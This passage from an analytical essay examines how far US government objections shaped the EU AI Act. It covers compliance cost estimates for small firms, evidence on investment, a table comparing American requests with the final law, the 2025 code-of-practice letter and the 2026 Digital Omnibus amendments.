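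Ordinary trade diplomacy could explain the papers just as well. Governments object to foreign laws that burden their exporters, even when no company asks them to. In 2022 the US government wrote that growing cooperation in the Trade and Technology Council had prompted many of its comments. That December, the US and the EU said openly in a joint roadmap that they might differ over who should assess risks and how to balance voluntary and binding rules. The law firm Mintz reported that analysts generally read the American position as "qualified disagreement" with the Act. Some of the 2022 requests, such as the wider exemption for foreign police and border agencies, had little to do with what Google or Microsoft were asking for.

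Companies could still have influenced the edits under this explanation. Trade officials usually find out what would hurt an industry by asking it, and the Borneo Bulletin reprint of Bloomberg's story mentions that BSA had engaged with both American and European officials on AI regulation. The State Department had therefore probably heard the industry's complaints before it wrote its edits, and those complaints probably influenced them. That doesn't show that any company saw the edits in advance. The Observatory sent its freedom of information requests to European authorities, whose records could show what companies had told Europeans, but any correspondence between the companies and the State Department would be in Washington.

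## Was the warning right, and did it change the law?

The State Department's 2023 warning is still hard to test, because most of the rules that would cost small firms money do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Only providers of general-purpose models, the final law's term for foundation models, have had substantial duties since August 2025. So the evidence consists of cost estimates, early complaints and the behaviour of investors who expected the rules.

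### What compliance costs a small firm

The best-known cost figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The researchers divided the draft's requirements into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by typical wages. The largest item was the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider of high-risk systems must have. Setting one up from nothing would cost between €193,000 and €330,000.

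Since this cost is largely fixed, €300,000 would be 15% of revenue for a firm that earns €2 million a year, and 0.0003% for one that earns €100 billion.

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the same Washington think tank as Nagrath, used the study's figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He also thought it would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and that one high-risk system could cost a small firm up to €400,000. The CEPS researchers objected that he had treated their maximum as the normal case. They said that only a minority of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already had some of the procedures in place. Both sides were arguing about a draft that predated ChatGPT, so neither estimated the cost of the duties for foundation models that the State Department criticized two years later.

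The obvious objection to the American argument is that few small firms would ever have to bear those duties. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, described providers of general-purpose systems as "the largest and most well-resourced companies in the world". But Stability AI, a British developer of open models, warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that regulating model development could stifle independent researchers and small developers, though it accepted strict oversight of commercial models.

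The negotiators partly accommodated both. Under the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of smaller open models are exempt from most of the documentation requirements. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that the original training took.

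As a result, a typical European start-up that builds a product on another company's model has no duties as a model provider. The heaviest duties fall on "a small number of leading AI companies" (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). The main European exception is Mistral, whose largest models probably cross the threshold.

The warning about small firms is much more convincing for high-risk systems. A ten-person company that sells hiring software would need the quality management system, the risk assessments and the paperwork, and it couldn't pass these duties on to the maker of the underlying model. The EU has since conceded part of the point. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, that compliance had become "heavier than expected". They also called the duty to make staff competent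 in AI a burden "particularly for smaller enterprises", and softened it to a duty to take supportive measures.

They gave no amounts, though, and blamed the extra burden on delays. Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and member states were late in setting up the authorities and the organisations that certify products. The EU institutions have an interest in blaming delays instead of the rules they wrote, but the explanation is plausible, since companies can't follow standards that haven't been finished.

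The US had predicted this problem in its 2022 paper. It asked for enough time to accredit the certifying organisations, and warned that products would otherwise be "hindered or delayed" in reaching the European market. Of the American forecasts, this one has probably held up best, and it seems to have attracted no attention at the time.

### Did investment leave?

Europe attracts far less AI investment than the US, but the gap is older than the Act. Gross (2025), in *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*, asked two American law professors about the Act's effect nine months after it entered into force, and neither offered data for his answer. Peter Salib thought the Act, as part of a longer European tradition of strict digital rules, was one factor keeping European countries out of the top positions, but was too new to have had much effect. Stavros Gadinis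 thought Europe's weaker market for technical staff and lack of large-scale financing mattered more.

Britain is a useful comparison because it has left the EU and has no AI Act of its own. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and about $4.5 billion in Britain. The comparison is imperfect because British firms that sell to the EU must follow the Act too, but a gap that large must have causes other than the Act.

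Better evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell relative to those for American firms after the law took effect in 2018. So European digital rules can deter investors, at least for a while. That makes the State Department's forecast reasonable, but nobody seems to have done a comparable study of the AI Act.

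Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that European politicians most wanted to protect, have fared differently. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, a month after the duties for model providers took effect. Aleph Alpha had stopped competing to build large general-purpose models a year earlier, and its founder said that a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. Mistral might have raised more without the Act, but its success is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the warning. Aleph Alpha seems to have retreated because of competition from much richer companies.

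### American requests and the final law

The table compares the known American requests with the version of the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| US request | Parliament's text | Final AI Act | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: experts who check foundation models need only be "sufficiently" independent | Independent experts as an example of a suitable method | No article requires providers to use them | Microsoft, Google |
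| 2023: focus on how people use AI | Duties for providers of all foundation models | Duties for model providers, heavier for the most powerful models | France, Germany, Italy, Microsoft, Mistral |
| 2022: separate the duties of general-purpose providers from those of high-risk providers | Separate duties | Separate duties | Google, Microsoft |
| 2022: narrow the definition of AI | Definition taken from the OECD | Close to the OECD's, without systems that only follow rules written by people | Parliament, technology companies |
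| 2022: assess each system's risk individually | Providers could claim an exemption, and authorities could object | Providers may exempt themselves under set conditions | The Council, technology companies |
| 2022: limit access to source code | Access to trained models if other checks fail | Access to source code if other checks fail | The Council had already drafted limits |
| 2022: avoid procedures that weigh too heavily on small firms | Sandboxes, some exemptions for research and open source | Simpler documents, lower maximum fines, priority in sandboxes | Parliament, the Council, business groups |

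On independent experts, the US got more than it had asked for. The Council of the EU circulated a compromise on 28 November 2023 that required model evaluation without mentioning outside experts. The final law doesn't require providers to use them either, although it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The preamble treats internal and independent testing by providers as alternatives. Microsoft got the deletion it wanted from the providers' duties, and the State Department's milder wording appears nowhere in them. In 2025, the EU's code of practice brought outside experts back into providers' own testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter must generally have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

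The broader request of 2023 failed, since the final law regulates models, though more lightly than Parliament had proposed. The Council presidency described the duties in its compromise as "very limited" and wrote that it had taken account of "most recent feedback" from the member states. France, Germany and Italy had sent their non-paper ten days earlier, so they are a more likely source of the lighter rules than the US. The US may have encouraged other governments in private, but there is no record of it.

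The final law's computing threshold is hard to reconcile with much American influence at the end of the negotiations. The November compromise presumed that models trained with more than 10^26 operations had high capability, the same threshold that President Biden's executive order had used a month before. The threshold in the final law is ten times lower, so the EU's strictest rules for models apply to models trained with less computing power than the American reporting duty covered.

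The 2022 requests match the final law more closely, but most were already on course to be adopted. The US asked for a definition of AI in "the spirit of the OECD definition" but more specific. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that includes the US. Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament adopts its version of AI Act* (2023) notes that Parliament had adopted the OECD's wording by June 2023, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Act's Passage and Lessons for US Policymakers* describes the final definition as similar. The American request may have helped, but the US had also had a say in the wording that Parliament borrowed.

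The exemption from high-risk status has a similar history. When the US wrote its 2022 paper, the Council's draft already exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The final law exempts a system on the list of sensitive uses if it only does something like carry out a narrow procedural task or improve finished human work. The provider assesses this itself, and a system that profiles people never qualifies. The exemption gives companies some of the individual assessment the US wanted.

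The US did not get most of what it wanted on source code. It asked for a definition of "necessary" access and a role for the owner in the decision, and got neither. It also asked for authorities to return or destroy the information they collect, and the law comes close to this by requiring them to delete it once they no longer need it.

No known change in the Act can be credited to the US alone. Nearly every US request that succeeded matched what at least one European institution or a large company also wanted, and the institutions had votes on the Act.

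### The letter of April 2025

The next American intervention came under President Trump, over the code of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that the code details how providers of general-purpose models can carry out their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the draft. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form.

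Politico obtained the letter, and Haeck (2025) quoted it in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*. The Mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" and asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation". Haeck noted that this resembled the complaint American companies and their lobbyists had been making for months.

It is less certain that the US asked the EU to pause the whole Act. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), the 29 April version of the agency's story, cites an anonymous source who said the letter asked the EU to put the Act's implementation on hold until it had dealt with the American concerns. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, an earlier version by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, doesn't contain this claim, and neither does Haeck's article. The source may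 well be right, but the claim needs more support than one anonymous person.

The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the code. An official in its AI Office said this was because participants had asked for longer consultations, according to *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025). The official also saw no sign that American companies had changed their attitude to the code since Trump took office. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and the duties for model providers took effect on 2 August as planned, without the pause that the US may have requested.

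In March, Brando Benifei and other lawmakers protested because the code's drafters had made some tests voluntary, including tests for large-scale discrimination. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the change. The American letter came a month later, so it can't explain the change, although the drafters could have anticipated Washington's reaction without it. Meta refused to sign the code. Google agreed to sign, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the first, but that it still feared the Act would slow Europe down.

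### The Digital Omnibus

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. A first round of final talks collapsed in April 2026, but negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendments became law on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

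The Council of the European Union's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates for high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. All small and medium-sized firms may now set up a simpler quality management system, which only firms with fewer than ten employees could do before. Some other relief extends to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. ACT, a trade group, had lobbied for this. But the Omnibus also made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

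Parts of this look like a late success for the American papers. In 2022 the US asked how the EU would avoid conflicts between the Act and its medical device rules, and the Omnibus created a procedure for limiting duplicate requirements. The help for smaller firms also fits the 2023 warning. But the duties on model providers, the main target of the 2023 paper, stayed largely the same.

But the push for simpler rules began before Trump returned to office. National leaders had asked for them in October 2024, after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. By the summer of 2025, as CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes, European leaders who feared falling behind a deregulating US were calling for a pause. The example of US deregulation may have influenced them more than US written objections did.

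German industry also wanted changes. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talls stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed lighter rules for industrial AI and that Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". In this round, Parliament pressed to move products out of the Act's direct reach, while the Council resisted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Germany's Social Democrats warned that the proposed changes would be better for foreign companies than for European ones. The State Department had predicted the opposite in 2023, that looser rules would help European firms compete.

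### How the American case has changed

The Trump administration still uses the argument about innovation, and it still writes privately to the Commission and selected governments. But in 2023 US diplomats presented their objections as concern for Europe's economy, whereas Trump has called European technology rules "a form of taxation" and accuses the EU of treating American companies unfairly. The legal argument has also changed, because the 2023 paper criticised a draft of the Act, while in 2025 the Mission complained that the code went beyond the finished Act.

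The threats have mostly concerned other laws. In July 2026 American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the EU's rules for competition and online platforms, a step that could lead to tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On AI, the administration has tried to persuade other countries not to copy Europe, as it did at a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, where Elon Musk said that new things in the EU were "generally default illegal".

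Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Axios at the same meeting that the two sides often end up with similar safeguards. According to Axios' *EU tech chief*, the administration now reviews some advanced models before release under a voluntary framework that gives the government access for up to 30 days. Companies can refuse, an important difference from the AI Act. Still, examining a model before anyone has used it goes beyond looking at how people use AI, which is all the State Department wanted the Europeans to do in 2023.

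In November 2026 the US asked European governments to endorse a wider version of Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected, partly because they feared for their freedom to regulate and partly because the text's definitions were too vague.
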